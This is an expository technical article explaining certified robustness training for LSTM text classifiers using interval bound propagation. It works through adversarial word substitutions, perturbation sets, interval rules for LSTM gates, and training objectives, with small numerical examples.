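# Certified training of recurrent neural networks for text with interval bounds

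## What does it mean to guarantee that a text classifier is robust?

A text classifier is a program that sorts pieces of writing into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. Modern classifiers are usually neural networks, which learn the task from labelled examples. Such a network can be accurate on ordinary text and still change its answer after an edit that no human reader would care about. Researchers call the edited text an *adversarial example*. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, describe a review containing the words "I've finally found a movie worse than". Their classifier correctly labelled it negative, but labelled it positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Programmable Transformations in LSTMs*, report a network that classified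 "this is pretty dicey material" correctly but misclassified "this becomes pretty pretty dicey material", in which the full stop was also doubled.

Testers can look for edits to a text that change a classifier's answer, but finding none proves little, because they may not have tried every edit that could change it. A guarantee of robustness is a proof that no edit from a stated list changes the classifier's answer on a particular text, such as a review. Certified training adjusts the network so that these proofs succeed on as many texts as possible.

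### How an LSTM turns words into an answer

A network computes with numbers, so the classifier first uses a table to convert each word to a vector, called its *word embedding*. Jia and colleagues start from vectors of 300 numbers. A recurrent network then processes the embeddings one at a time. After each word, it updates a vector called the *hidden state*, which summarizes the text so far.

In the simplest recurrent networks the training signal tends to shrink or grow exponentially over a long sequence, and the network has trouble learning connections between distant words. The LSTM (long short-term memory network), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a *memory cell* that can hold a value over many steps, and *gates* that control what enters and leaves it. Tai, Socher and Manning (2015), in *Improved Semantic Representations From Tree-Structured Long Short-Term Memory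 Networks*, build each step of the network from four weighted sums, one for each $k$ among $i$, $f$, $o$ and $u$:

$$
\begin{aligned}
a^k_t &= W_k\,x_t + U_k\,h_{t-1} + b_k && \text{weighted sums}\\
i_t &= \sigma(a^i_t) && \text{input gate}\\
f_t &= \sigma(a^f_t) && \text{forget gate}\\
o_t &= \sigma(a^o_t) && \text{output gate}\\
u_t &= \tanh(a^u_t) && \text{candidate content}\\
c_t &= i_t \odot u_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1} && \text{memory cell}\\
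h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t) && \text{hidden state}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $x_t$ is the embedding of the $t$-th word and $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous word. Each of the four sums has its own weight matrices $W_k$ and $U_k$ and its own vector $b_k$, all learned in training. The function $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, $\tanh$ maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate.

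Suppose, with made-up values, that one coordinate of the memory cell holds 0.8, its forget gate is 0.9, its input gate is 0.2 and its candidate content is −0.5. The new cell value is 0.2 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.62, so the cell keeps most of its old content and adds a little from the new word. With the output gate at 0.5, the hidden state is 0.5 × tanh(0.62), or about 0.28. The next word's gates depend on that value, so a change to one word can alter everything the network computes afterwards.

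After the last word, another small network converts the final hidden state (or an average of all the hidden states) into a score for each category, and the classifier picks the category with the highest score. A bidirectional LSTM, or Bi-LSTM, runs one LSTM forwards and another backwards over the text and joins their states. A Tree-LSTM processes a parse tree from the leaves up instead of reading the words in order. At each parent node, it combines the states of the children, with a separate forget gate for each child.

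Four datasets recur in the experiments:

- IMDB: film reviews, some of them hundreds of words long, which the classifier must label positive or negative.
- SST, the Stanford Sentiment Treebank: single sentences from film reviews, each with a parse tree and one of five labels from very negative to very positive.
- SST2: the two-label version of SST, which is smaller because it leaves out the neutral sentences.
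- SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference dataset: pairs of sentences, where the classifier must say whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. Attackers in these experiments may alter only the second sentence.

### The perturbation set and the worst-case loss

A proof that a classifier is robust to harmless edits requires a definition of which edits count as harmless. For a text $x$ with correct label $y$, the *perturbation set* $S(x)$ contains $x$ and every altered version of it for which the prediction must stay the same. A network is robust at $x$ if it predicts $y$ for every member of $S(x)$.

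For word substitution the definition is short. Each position $i$ in the text has a list $A_i$ of permitted words, which includes the original word, and the perturbation set contains every way of picking one word from each list:

$$S(x) = \{\, z_1 z_2 \dots z_n \;:\; z_i \in A_i \text{ for every } i \,\}.$$

Jia and colleagues fill these lists with near neighbours from a word-vector space that keeps antonyms apart. The same scheme can include other edits. Zhang and colleagues describe a perturbation set with a few rules, each with a limit on how many times it may apply. If the rules can change "movie" in their phrase "to the movie" to "film" or "movies", and can delete at most one of "to" and "the", then there are three choices for the noun and three for the deletion, counting no change as a choice in each case, so the set has nine members.

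We can check nine strings by running the network on each one, but the number of versions grows exponentially with the length of the text. A text of twenty words with three options at each position has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, versions. For the IMDB reviews, Jia and colleagues counted a median of 10³¹ permitted versions and a maximum of 10²⁷¹. A machine that checked a billion versions a second would need about 300 trillion years for the median review.

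Testing each word separately does not guarantee robustness either, because swaps that have no effect individually can change the classifier's output when combined. One of the failures that Jia and colleagues describe involved fifteen changed words. They also considered a simpler approach, giving all interchangeable words the same embedding so that no swap could change the output. But if one word is interchangeable with a second, and the second with a third, all three must share an embedding, even if the first and third differ in meaning. When they grouped a vocabulary of 50,000 words this way, 19,122 fell into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". A sentiment classifier with these embeddings would be robust to every swap but useless, because it could not tell those words apart.

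Training needs a number to minimise, and not only a yes or no. The *loss* $L_\theta(x, y)$ measures how badly a network with parameters $\theta$ does on the text $x$ when the right label is $y$. The *worst-case loss* is the largest loss on any member of the perturbation set:

$$\max_{z \in S(x)} L_\theta(z, y).$$

Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small on the training texts as they stand. Robust training puts the worst case in its place, which gives a minimum over a maximum:

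$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\, \max_{z \in S(x)} L_\theta(z, y) \,\right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over examples from the data $D$. One can picture a contest in which an adversary picks the most damaging version of each text and the trainer then adjusts the parameters against that choice. The inner maximum is as far out of reach as the enumeration was, so every practical method puts something else in its place. Adversarial training searches for a damaging version and uses its loss, which can never exceed the true maximum. Certified training computes a number that can never fall below it.

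### Measuring robustness from above and below

*Robust accuracy* is the share of test texts that the network classifies correctly under every member of the perturbation set. Two measurable substitutes bound it. *Attack accuracy*, the share of texts that the network still classifies correctly after a given search for a damaging version, is an upper bound because the search can miss a damaging version that exists. *Certified accuracy* is the share for which a proof shows that the network is right on the whole perturbation set. Since a proof attempt can fail even when the network is right on the whole set, this gives a lower bound.

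Five invented test sentences show how the figures come apart.

| Sentence | Right as written | Right after attack | Right on whole set | Proved right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a warm and funny film | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| the plot makes no sense | yes | yes | yes | no |
| two hours well spent | yes | yes | no | no |
| i expected more | yes | no | no | no |
| not bad at all | no | no | no | no |
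| Accuracy | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

The search missed a version of "two hours well spent" that the classifier gets wrong, so attack accuracy is higher than the true robust accuracy. The classifier gets every version of "The plot makes no sense" right, but the proof method was too imprecise to show it. In practice, nobody can fill in the fourth column for long texts, so we have to rely on the columns on either side of it.

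Robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and attack accuracy, so a smaller gap between them gives a more precise estimate. Jia and colleagues attacked LSTMs on 1,000 IMDB reviews with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered reviews and repeatedly mutates and recombines them. An LSTM with certified training had an attack accuracy of 64.7% and a certified accuracy of 63.0%, so its robust accuracy was known to within two points. For a second LSTM, trained on randomly altered copies of the reviews, the figures were 33.0% and 0.0%, so its robust accuracy could lie anywhere in that range. Certification was also much faster than the attack. For a convolutional network, which scans short windows of words, certifying 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while attacking them took over three hours.

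A classifier with low certified accuracy may still be robust. Zhang and colleagues kept some of their perturbation sets small enough to enumerate, so they could measure robust accuracy exactly, which they call exhaustive accuracy. One of these sets allowed up to two deletions of stop words (words such as "the" and "of") and up to two synonym swaps in SST2 sentences. An ordinary LSTM had a robust accuracy of 68.9% under these changes. An attack called HotFlip gave an estimate of 71.9%, while the certifier could prove a robust accuracy of only 4.6%. Attacks can overestimate robust accuracy, though their error was smaller in this experiment. When the set allowed duplicated words instead of deletions, HotFlip gave an estimate of 64.0% for the same network, whose true robust accuracy was 55.1%.

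*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness that deals mostly with images, describes attack as an over-estimate and verification as an under-estimate of the same quantity. It notes that when a certifier fails on an input, either the network is not robust there or the method is too loose. A *complete* verifier fails only where a damaging input exists, so its failure would show that the network is not robust. Enumeration is complete. For neural networks in general, however, complete verification is NP-complete, which leaves little hope of a method that is both exact and fast on large networks. Certified training therefore uses methods that sometimes fail to prove robustness even where it holds.

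### Computing with sets instead of sentences

The proofs come from *abstract interpretation*, a technique that Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in 1977 for checking ordinary computer programs. It runs the program once on a description of a whole set of inputs, instead of on each input separately. The description has to be a simple shape, or the computation would be as hard as running the program on every input. At every step, the analysis replaces the exact set of results with a shape that must include every value the program can produce, but may also include values it never produces.

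That last condition is *soundness*, and the whole guarantee hangs on it. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, states it for the simplest shape, the *interval* $[l, u]$, which contains all numbers from $l$ to $u$. Let $f$ be some operation in the network and $f^a$ its counterpart on intervals. Then $f^a$ is sound if

$$f(x) \in f^a([l,u]) \quad \text{for every } x \in [l,u].$$

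If each operation in a network has a sound counterpart, the chain of counterparts is sound for the network as a whole.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the first step with embeddings that are single numbers. Let "movie" be 0.1 and "film" be 0.15. The smallest interval containing both is [0.1, 0.15], which also contains values such as 0.12 that do not represent any word. If the network multiplies its input by 10 and subtracts 1, the output interval is [0, 0.5], which contains the outputs for both words, 0 and 0.5.

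Real embeddings have many coordinates, and each coordinate gets its own interval. The product of these intervals is a *box*. With a second, invented coordinate, "movie" might be (0.1, 0.8) and "film" (0.15, 0.3). The smallest box containing both is a rectangle with the two words at opposite corners, and its other corners, (0.1, 0.3) and (0.15, 0.8), match no word. With three hundred coordinates and a handful of synonyms, nearly all the points in the box match no word, but the proof has to hold for them too.

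Boxes also need merging, because different edits can lead the network to the same point in a text with different hidden states. The *join* of two boxes, written $\sqcup$, is the smallest box that contains both. In one dimension,

$$[l, u] \sqcup [l', u'] = [\min(l, l'), \max(u, u')].$$

The join of [1, 2] and [10, 12] is [1, 12]. This is sound because it contains every value from either interval, though it is imprecise because it also includes values such as 5 that were in neither. One box now represents both cases, so the number of boxes does not grow rapidly with the number of sentences.

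The computation ends with an interval for the classifier's output. Suppose a score above zero means "positive" and the review is positive. If the final interval is [0.4, 2.1], every permitted version of the review scores at least 0.4, and the certificate is complete. Covering all 10³¹ versions takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs of the network, one for the lower bounds and one for the upper. If the interval is [−0.3, 2.1], the result is inconclusive, because the −0.3 may be the score of a real version of the review or may come from a point in a box that doesn't correspond to any sentence.

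Intervals easily produce such false alarms because they do not track how two quantities depend on each other. Albarghouthi gives a tiny network that computes $x + (-x)$, which is always zero. But for the input interval [0, 1], interval arithmetic adds [0, 1] to [−1, 0] and gets [−1, 1].

The same procedure can bound the loss. Treating the loss as the network's last operation and passing the boxes through it gives an interval whose upper end is at least as large as the worst-case loss. This bound can be computed without searching for the worst sentence, and gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting a network's parameters in small steps, can lower it. Albarghouthi points out that the interval calculation may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. Training against the upper bound pushes the parameters towards values that keep the intervals narrow enough for the proof to succeed.

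## How do intervals pass from word embeddings through an LSTM?

An LSTM step consists of weighted sums, the functions $\sigma$ and $\tanh$, multiplications and additions, and each needs its own sound interval rule. Passing intervals through these operations in turn is called *interval bound propagation* (IBP). Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) gave the rules for weighted sums and activation functions in their work on image classifiers, *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. Jia and colleagues added a box for word choices, and rules for multiplication and softmax. Below, $\underline{v}$ and $\overline{v}$ are the lower and upper bounds on a quantity $v$, and $[v]$ is the interval between them.

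### A box for each word

Let $\phi(w)$ be the embedding of the word $w$, and let $A_t$ be the list of permitted words at position $t$. In each coordinate $j$, the box runs from the smallest value among the permitted words to the largest:

$$\underline{x}_{t,j} = \min_{w \in A_t} \phi(w)_j, \qquad \overline{x}_{t,j} = \max_{w \in A_t} \phi(w)_j.$$

The box is sound because every permitted embedding lies between these limits. If the list contains only the original word, the box has zero width. The length of the list doesn't affect the amount of computation after this step.

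### Weighted sums

For a weighted sum, it is easier to describe an interval by its centre $\mu = (\underline{v} + \overline{v})/2$ and its radius $r = (\overline{v} - \underline{v})/2$. The four sums inside the LSTM then have

$$
\begin{aligned}
\mu(a^k_t) &= W_k\,\mu(x_t) + U_k\,\mu(h_{t-1}) + b_k,\\
r(a^k_t) &= |W_k|\,r(x_t) + |U_k|\,r(h_{t-1}),
\end{aligned}
$$

where $|W_k|$ is the matrix $W_k$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. The bounds are $\mu - r$ and $\mu + r$. To see why they are sound, move one input away from its centre by at most its radius. The sum then shifts by at most that radius times the size of the weight. In the worst case all the shifts point the same way, and the box has a corner where they do, so for any one sum the rule gives the exact range over the box. Gowal and colleagues prefer this form because it takes two matrix multiplications, where working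 with the endpoints directly would take four.

The made-up embeddings from earlier, (0.1, 0.8) for "movie" and (0.15, 0.3) for "film", have a box with centre (0.125, 0.55) and radius (0.025, 0.25). A sum with weights 10 and −1 has centre 0.7 and radius 0.5, so its interval is [0.2, 1.2]. The two words give exactly 0.2 and 1.2, so the interval is as tight as possible. With weights 10 and 1, both words give exactly 1.8, but the interval is [1.3, 2.3] because the box has two corners that match no word.

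We could have avoided that loss by computing the sum for each word first and then drawing the interval. Jia and colleagues point out that the box isn't needed until the network first combines information from different words. They therefore put a small learned layer between their fixed word vectors and the box, so that training can arrange the synonyms in a shape that a box fits well.

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, apply the same idea to a whole sentence. They allow an attacker at most $\delta$ substitutions. One box per word ignores that limit, since it also covers sentences in which every word has changed. So they start from the $M$ sentences that differ from the original in one place. Let $x_0$ be the vector for the whole original sentence and $d_m$ the change that the $m$-th substitution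 makes to it. Their shape is the convex hull (the smallest convex set) of $x_0$ and the points $x_0 + \delta d_m$. A sentence with $\delta$ substitutions lies inside it because it is an average of $\delta$ of those points:

$$x_0 + d_1 + \dots + d_\delta = \frac{1}{\delta}\sum_{k=1}^{\delta} (x_0 + \delta d_k).$$

With fewer substitutions, $x_0$ fills the remaining places in the average. A weighted sum over such a shape takes its extreme values at the corners, so it is enough to pass the $M+1$ corners through the first layer and use ordinary intervals after that. Their classifier is a convolutional network, whose first layer receives the whole sentence. An LSTM takes in one word at a time, so a limit on the number of edits requires a different way to keep track of them.

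### Activation functions and gates

Both $\sigma$ and $\tanh$ are increasing functions. If $a$ lies between $\underline{a}$ and $\overline{a}$, then $\sigma(a)$ lies between $\sigma(\underline{a})$ and $\sigma(\overline{a})$, so we just apply the function to the two endpoints:

$$\sigma([\underline{a}, \overline{a}]) = [\sigma(\underline{a}), \sigma(\overline{a})], \qquad \tanh([\underline{a}, \overline{a}]) = [\tanh(\underline{a}), \tanh(\overline{a})].$$

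Multiplication takes more care, because a negative factor turns a lower bound into an upper one. The rule is to try all four combinations of endpoints:

$$[\underline{p}, \overline{p}] \otimes [\underline{q}, \overline{q}] = [\min C, \max C], \qquad C = \{\underline{p}\,\underline{q},\; \underline{p}\,\overline{q},\; \overline{p}\,\underline{q},\; \overline{p}\,\overline{q}\}.$$

For any fixed $q$, the product $pq$ is linear in $p$, so its extremes lie at the ends of $p$'s interval. The same is true of $q$ for any fixed $p$, so the smallest and largest products are among the four obtained by multiplying an endpoint of one interval by an endpoint of the other. For a forget gate in [0.2, 0.9] and an old memory in [−1, 2], these four products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result is [−0.9, 1.8].

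For addition, we add the lower bounds together and the upper bounds together. The whole LSTM step then becomes

$$
\begin{aligned}
[i_t] = \sigma([a^i_t]), \quad [f_t] &= \sigma([a^f_t]), \quad [o_t] = \sigma([a^o_t]), \quad [u_t] = \tanh([a^u_t]),\\
[c_t] &= [i_t] \otimes [u_t] + [f_t] \otimes [c_{t-1}],\\
[h_t] &= [o_t] \otimes \tanh([c_t]).
\end{aligned}
$$

The calculation starts from $h_0 = c_0 = 0$, so the initial intervals have zero width. If the boxes after $t-1$ words contain the states from every permitted version of those words, then the rules put every possible state after $t$ words inside the new boxes. By induction, the final boxes contain the final states for every text in the perturbation set.

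This argument assumes exact real arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Albarghouthi notes that a network verified under that assumption may not be robust when it runs in finite-precision arithmetic.

### Attention and the final loss

Some classifiers also use *attention*. They give every word a score, convert the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and average the words' vectors with those weights. The conversion is the *softmax* function, which gives word $m$ the weight $e^{s_m} / \sum_j e^{s_j}$. A word's weight rises with its own score and falls as the other scores rise. Its upper bound therefore pairs its own highest score with the lowest scores of the others:

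$$\frac{e^{\overline{s}_m}}{e^{\overline{s}_m} + \sum_{j \neq m} e^{\underline{s}_j}}.$$

Swapping the upper and lower bounds in the formula for a weight's upper bound gives its lower bound. If two words both have scores in [0, 1], each weight gets the interval [0.27, 0.73]. The two upper bounds add up to 1.46, even though the actual weights always add up to 1.

The scores are often dot products of two vectors that both vary, so the rule for weighted sums, which assumes fixed weights, does not apply. Jia and colleagues instead apply the four-corner rule to each pair of coordinates and add the results. They also work with the logarithm of softmax, because exponentials of large scores overflow. To handle all the words at once, they sum the exponentials of every word's lowest score, then correct each word's own term, which requires $\log(e^{\overline{s}} - e^{\underline{s}})$. They rewrite this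 as $\overline{s} + \log(1 - e^{\underline{s} - \overline{s}})$ and compute the second term with one of two standard routines, depending on whether the interval is wider than $\log 2$.

With two classes and a single score $s$, the usual loss for a positive review is $\log(1 + e^{-s})$. This loss falls as $s$ rises, so its upper bound is $\log(1 + e^{-\underline{s}})$, where $\underline{s}$ is the lower bound on the score. A score interval of [0.4, 2.1] gives a loss of at most 0.51, and [−0.3, 2.1] gives at most 0.85.

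With more classes, Gowal and colleagues build a worst-case score vector $\hat{z}$ in which the correct class $y$ gets its lower bound and every other class its upper bound:

$$\hat{z}_y = \underline{z}_y, \qquad \hat{z}_k = \overline{z}_k \ \text{ for } k \neq y.$$

The loss at $\hat{z}$ is at least as large as the worst-case loss. If $\underline{z}_y$ exceeds every other entry of $\hat{z}$, the network is certified on that text.

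At the final layer, we can get tighter bounds by subtracting the rival class's weights from the correct class's weights before computing the score intervals. Suppose that one hidden value $h$ lies in [0.1, 0.5], the correct class scores $2h$, and its rival scores $h$. The correct class always scores higher, but the separate intervals [0.2, 1] and [0.1, 0.5] overlap, so the proof fails. If we subtract the weights first, the difference between the scores is $h$, whose interval [0.1, 0.5] lies above zero, so the proof succeeds.

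### One cell, worked in full

Let the embedding be a single number $x$, equal to 0 for one permitted word and 1 for the other. The cell state and hidden state both start at 0, so the forget gate has no effect at the first step. Let the input gate be $\sigma(x)$, the candidate $\tanh(x)$ and the output gate $\sigma(-4x)$.

| Quantity | Word 0 | Word 1 | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input gate $i$ | 0.5 | 0.731 | [0.5, 0.731] |
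| Candidate $u$ | 0 | 0.762 | [0, 0.762] |
| Memory $c = i \times u$ | 0 | 0.557 | [0, 0.557] |
| $\tanh(c)$ | 0 | 0.506 | [0, 0.506] |
| Output gate $o$ | 0.5 | 0.018 | [0.018, 0.5] |
| Hidden state $h = o \times \tanh(c)$ | 0 | 0.009 | [0, 0.253] |

In every row but the last, both ends of the interval are values that real words produce. The upper bound of 0.253 on the hidden state is about 28 times the largest true value.

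One cause is that the interval also covers the values between the word embeddings. If we compute the cell exactly for every $x$ from 0 to 1, the hidden state peaks at about 0.039, near $x = 0.33$, compared with a maximum of 0.009 over the words alone.

The rest of the error, from 0.039 up to 0.253, comes from treating the output gate and the memory as independent. The bound multiplies the output gate for word 0, which is 0.5, by $\tanh(c)$ for word 1, which is 0.506, but no single value of $x$ gives both. As $x$ runs from 0 to 1, the pair $(o, \tanh(c))$ follows a curve from (0.5, 0) to (0.018, 0.506). The interval rule replaces this curve with a rectangle and takes the maximum at the corner (0.5, 0.506), which is far from the curve.

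Splitting the input interval shows the difference between the two causes. Running the calculation separately on [0, 0.5] and [0.5, 1] gives upper bounds of 0.140 and 0.060, so the overall upper bound falls from 0.253 to 0.140. Finer splits lower it towards 0.039, but cannot take it below that as long as the pieces still cover the space between the words.

In *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also identify the products of a gate with the memory or the candidate as the key difficulty in verifying an LSTM. They enclose each product between two tilted planes, which preserve some of the relation between the factors.

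### What builds up from word to word

Now let the cell read a longer text, with a constant forget gate of 0.9 and the same two words permitted at each position. Each step keeps nine tenths of the memory interval's old width and adds 0.557:

$$w_t = 0.9\,w_{t-1} + 0.557.$$

The width is 0.557 after one word, 1.058 after two and 1.509 after three, and it approaches 0.557 / (1 − 0.9) = 5.57. With a forget gate of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the limit would be ten times as high, because the cell keeps more of the width from earlier words.

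A wide interval can still be tight. In this cell, a text of all 0s leaves the memory at 0 and a text of all 1s reaches the upper bound at every step, so the permitted edits can move the memory to either end of the interval.

Recurrent weights loosen the memory's bounds, because they feed the hidden state, whose interval is already too wide, back into the gates and the candidate. Suppose the candidate becomes $\tanh(x_t + 4h_{t-1})$, and let the second word be 0 with no substitutes allowed. After the first word the true hidden state is either 0 or 0.009, so the second candidate is at most about 0.036. But the hidden state's interval extends to 0.253, which gives the candidate an upper bound of 0.766. The memory's upper bound after two words is then 0.884, although its true value never exceeds 0.519. Without the recurrent weight, the upper bound and the true maximum would both be 0.501.

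*Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) derives formulas for how sensitive an LSTM cell is to each of its inputs. A small change in the previous cell state reaches the new hidden state multiplied by $o_t$, $f_t$ and the slope of $\tanh$ at $c_t$. None of these factors is larger than 1, so the change cannot grow. A change in the previous hidden state passes through the recurrent matrices $U_k$, whose entries can be any size.

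The absolute values in the radius rule can loosen the bounds further. For example, a recurrent matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) only rotates two hidden coordinates. Rotation preserves lengths, so the true set of states never spreads out. But the radius rule drops the minus sign, so equal radii grow by a factor of 1.4 at every step, and after ten steps the box is about 29 times as wide as at the start. In an LSTM, the gates and $\tanh$ stop this growth by keeping every hidden value between −1 and 1, but an interval that spans that whole range gives no information about the hidden value.

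Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, describe the same build-up in simpler recurrent networks, even with linear relaxation, which bounds each activation function between two straight lines and gives tighter results than intervals. Jia and colleagues suspect that this build-up explains why their LSTM had a lower certified accuracy on IMDB than their convolutional network, 63.0% against 74.2%. They may be right, but the LSTM's accuracy under attack was only 1.7 points above its certified accuracy, so after certified training the bounds can't have been very loose on most reviews. The LSTM may instead have lost accuracy because training forced it to keep its intervals narrow.

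An LSTM can have tight bounds even when it must remember the first word until the end of a sequence. In an artificial task designed by Jia and colleagues, an LSTM had to decide whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. After training on 4,000 sequences of 3 to 10 words, it reached a certified accuracy of 100% on 1,000 test sequences, though even ten words is very short compared with a film review. A cell could achieve this by keeping its input gate almost closed for the words in between, so that they add almost nothing to the width of the memory interval.

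### When the proof fails

When the proof fails, the network may or may not be robust, and the one-word cell above can illustrate both cases. If a classifier uses this cell and answers "positive" whenever the hidden state is below 0.1, both permitted words get that answer, so the classifier is robust. The proof still fails because the interval [0, 0.253] extends past 0.1. If the threshold is 0.005 instead, word 0 still gives "positive" but word 1, at 0.009, does not. This classifier is not robust, and the proof fails with the same interval.

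Finding a damaging text would show that the network is not robust, and a tighter calculation can sometimes show that it is. Lin and Hong give a made-up example of a tighter calculation. At first, the correct class scores at least 0.18 and a rival at most 0.21, so the proof fails. They then choose a hidden unit whose input could be positive or negative and calculate the bounds separately for each case. If the input is positive, the correct class scores at least 0.23 and the rival at most 0.19. If it is negative, the figures are 0.27 and 0.17. The correct class wins in both cases, so the proof succeeds. Each further split can double the number of cases, so their program stops at a fixed depth and returns "unknown" if it still has no proof.

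## How does a bound become a training signal?

A network trained in the ordinary way has very little robustness for the interval calculation to prove. Jia and colleagues trained an LSTM this way on IMDB and could certify none of their 1,000 test reviews. Tighter bounds would not have helped much, because their genetic attack cut the same network's accuracy to 6.9%. Certified training therefore has to make the network robust on more reviews and keep the intervals narrow enough to prove that robustness.

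### From images to text

The method comes from image classification. In the usual set-up, an attacker may change the brightness of every pixel by up to a small amount ε, so the perturbation set is a box and the first step of the interval calculation is exact. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev trained image classifiers on such bounds in 2018, using more detailed shapes as well as boxes. Later that year, Gowal and colleagues found that plain boxes were enough, provided training used the worst-case scores in its loss, merged the last layer with the comparison between classes, and enlarged the boxes gradually.

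Gowal and colleagues' results surprised people who expected better training to need tighter bounds. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they let each pixel change by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. The share of test images without a correct and proved answer fell from 19.32% for the best earlier method to 8.05%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 78.22% to 67.96% with changes of up to 8/255. They trained with intervals but obtained these figures with a slow exact solver, so the figures don't measure how tight the intervals had become.

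Text has no natural ε, because an attacker either replaces a word or leaves it alone. Two groups adapted the method to text in 2019. Jia and colleagues included LSTMs among their networks, while Huang and colleagues used only convolutional networks.

### The objective and its gradient

Let $\overline{L}_\theta(x, y)$ be the upper bound on the worst-case loss. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted combination of the ordinary loss and this bound:

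$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y) \in D} (1-\kappa)\,L_\theta(x,y) + \kappa\,\overline{L}_\theta(x,y), \qquad 0 \le \kappa \le 1.$$

With κ at 0 this is ordinary training, and with κ at 1 only the bound counts. (Gowal and colleagues and Huang and colleagues attach κ to the ordinary loss instead, so their values run the other way.)

Suppose a positive review scores 1.5 as written, and its score has a lower bound of −0.3 over all its permitted versions. The ordinary loss is $\log(1+e^{-1.5})$, or 0.20, and the upper bound on the loss over those versions is $\log(1+e^{0.3})$, or 0.85. With κ at 0.8, the objective is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.72.

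Every interval rule consists of ordinary arithmetic, minima and maxima, so backpropagation, the standard way to compute how much each parameter affects a loss, works on the bound as it does on the ordinary loss. The slope of $\log(1+e^{-s})$ is $-\sigma(-s)$, so training raises both the score and its lower bound. The slope has size 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.04 for the score of 1.5 and 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46 for the lower bound, so nearly all the training signal from this review comes from the bound. If the lower bound had been 3, its slope would have had size only 0.04. Most of the training signal therefore comes from reviews that the network cannot yet certify or certifies only narrowly.

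An interval's lower bound is its centre minus its radius, so training can increase it by raising the centre or cutting the radius. The interval [0.4, 2.1], for example, has centre 1.25 and radius 0.85. Raising the centre by 0.5 or cutting the radius by 0.5 lifts the lower bound to 0.9 and reduces the loss bound from 0.51 to 0.34, but cutting the radius does not reduce the ordinary loss.

The two terms can also pull the same weight in opposite directions. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of hidden values with weights $v_j$. By the radius rule,

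$$\underline{s} = \sum_j \left( v_j\,\mu(h_j) - |v_j|\,r(h_j) \right) + b.$$

For a positive weight, the slope of $\underline{s}$ with respect to $v_j$ is $\mu(h_j) - r(h_j)$, the lower end of the interval for $h_j$. Suppose that interval is [−0.1, 0.5] and the unedited review gives $h_j = 0.3$. The ordinary loss pushes the weight up, because 0.3 is positive and so is the review. The bound pushes it down, because some permitted edit might lower $h_j$ to −0.1. With the forces from the review above, the downward push is 0.046 and the upward push is 0.011, so the weight falls. Over many reviews, the classifier comes to rely on hidden values that keep their sign under every permitted edit.

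The signal also reaches the gates further back. A gate's interval is much narrower when the gate is almost shut or almost fully open, because σ is nearly flat there. If the sum inside a gate can vary by 1 either way around 0, the gate ranges over [0.27, 0.73]. Around −5, the same variation gives [0.002, 0.018], which is about a thirtieth of the width. Training on the bound therefore favours input gates that are nearly shut for words with wide boxes. It also favours small recurrent weights, because the radius of the hidden state is multiplied by their absolute values at the next step.

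Forget gates involve a harder tradeoff, because an LSTM can narrow its intervals by forgetting, but a classifier of long reviews needs to retain information across many words. In the earlier example of a cell whose memory interval gained 0.557 at every word, a forget gate of 0.9 let the width approach 5.57, while a gate of 0.5 limits it to 1.11. But after ten more words, a gate of 0.9 keeps 35% of a word's contribution, and a gate of 0.5 keeps only 0.1%.

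The gradient finally reaches the boxes around the words. In each coordinate, the words with the smallest and largest values set the edges of the box, so only those words receive gradient from the edges, and training moves them inwards. Jia and colleagues keep their pretrained word vectors fixed, so the gradient instead updates the learned layer between those vectors and the boxes.

### Growing the boxes

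Using full-sized boxes from the start of training can lead to a bad solution. Suppose an untrained network gives a positive review a score interval of [−5, 5], so the loss bound is 5.01. Shrinking the output weights to zero narrows the interval to [0, 0] and lowers the bound to 0.69, but the network then gives every review the same score.

Gowal and colleagues therefore began with ε at 0 and raised it slowly, a step they describe as necessary. For text, Jia and colleagues invented an ε by shrinking each box towards the original word:

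$$\underline{x}_{t,j} \leftarrow \phi(x_t)_j - \varepsilon\,(\phi(x_t)_j - \underline{x}_{t,j}), \qquad \overline{x}_{t,j} \leftarrow \phi(x_t)_j + \varepsilon\,(\overline{x}_{t,j} - \phi(x_t)_j).$$

Here $\phi(x_t)$ is the embedding of the original word. With the earlier made-up embeddings, (0.1, 0.8) for "movie" and (0.15, 0.3) for "film", an ε of 0.5 gives "movie" the box [0.1, 0.125] × [0.55, 0.8], which doesn't contain "film". Until ε reaches 1, the bound isn't guaranteed to hold for the permitted texts and only serves to prepare the network for the full boxes.

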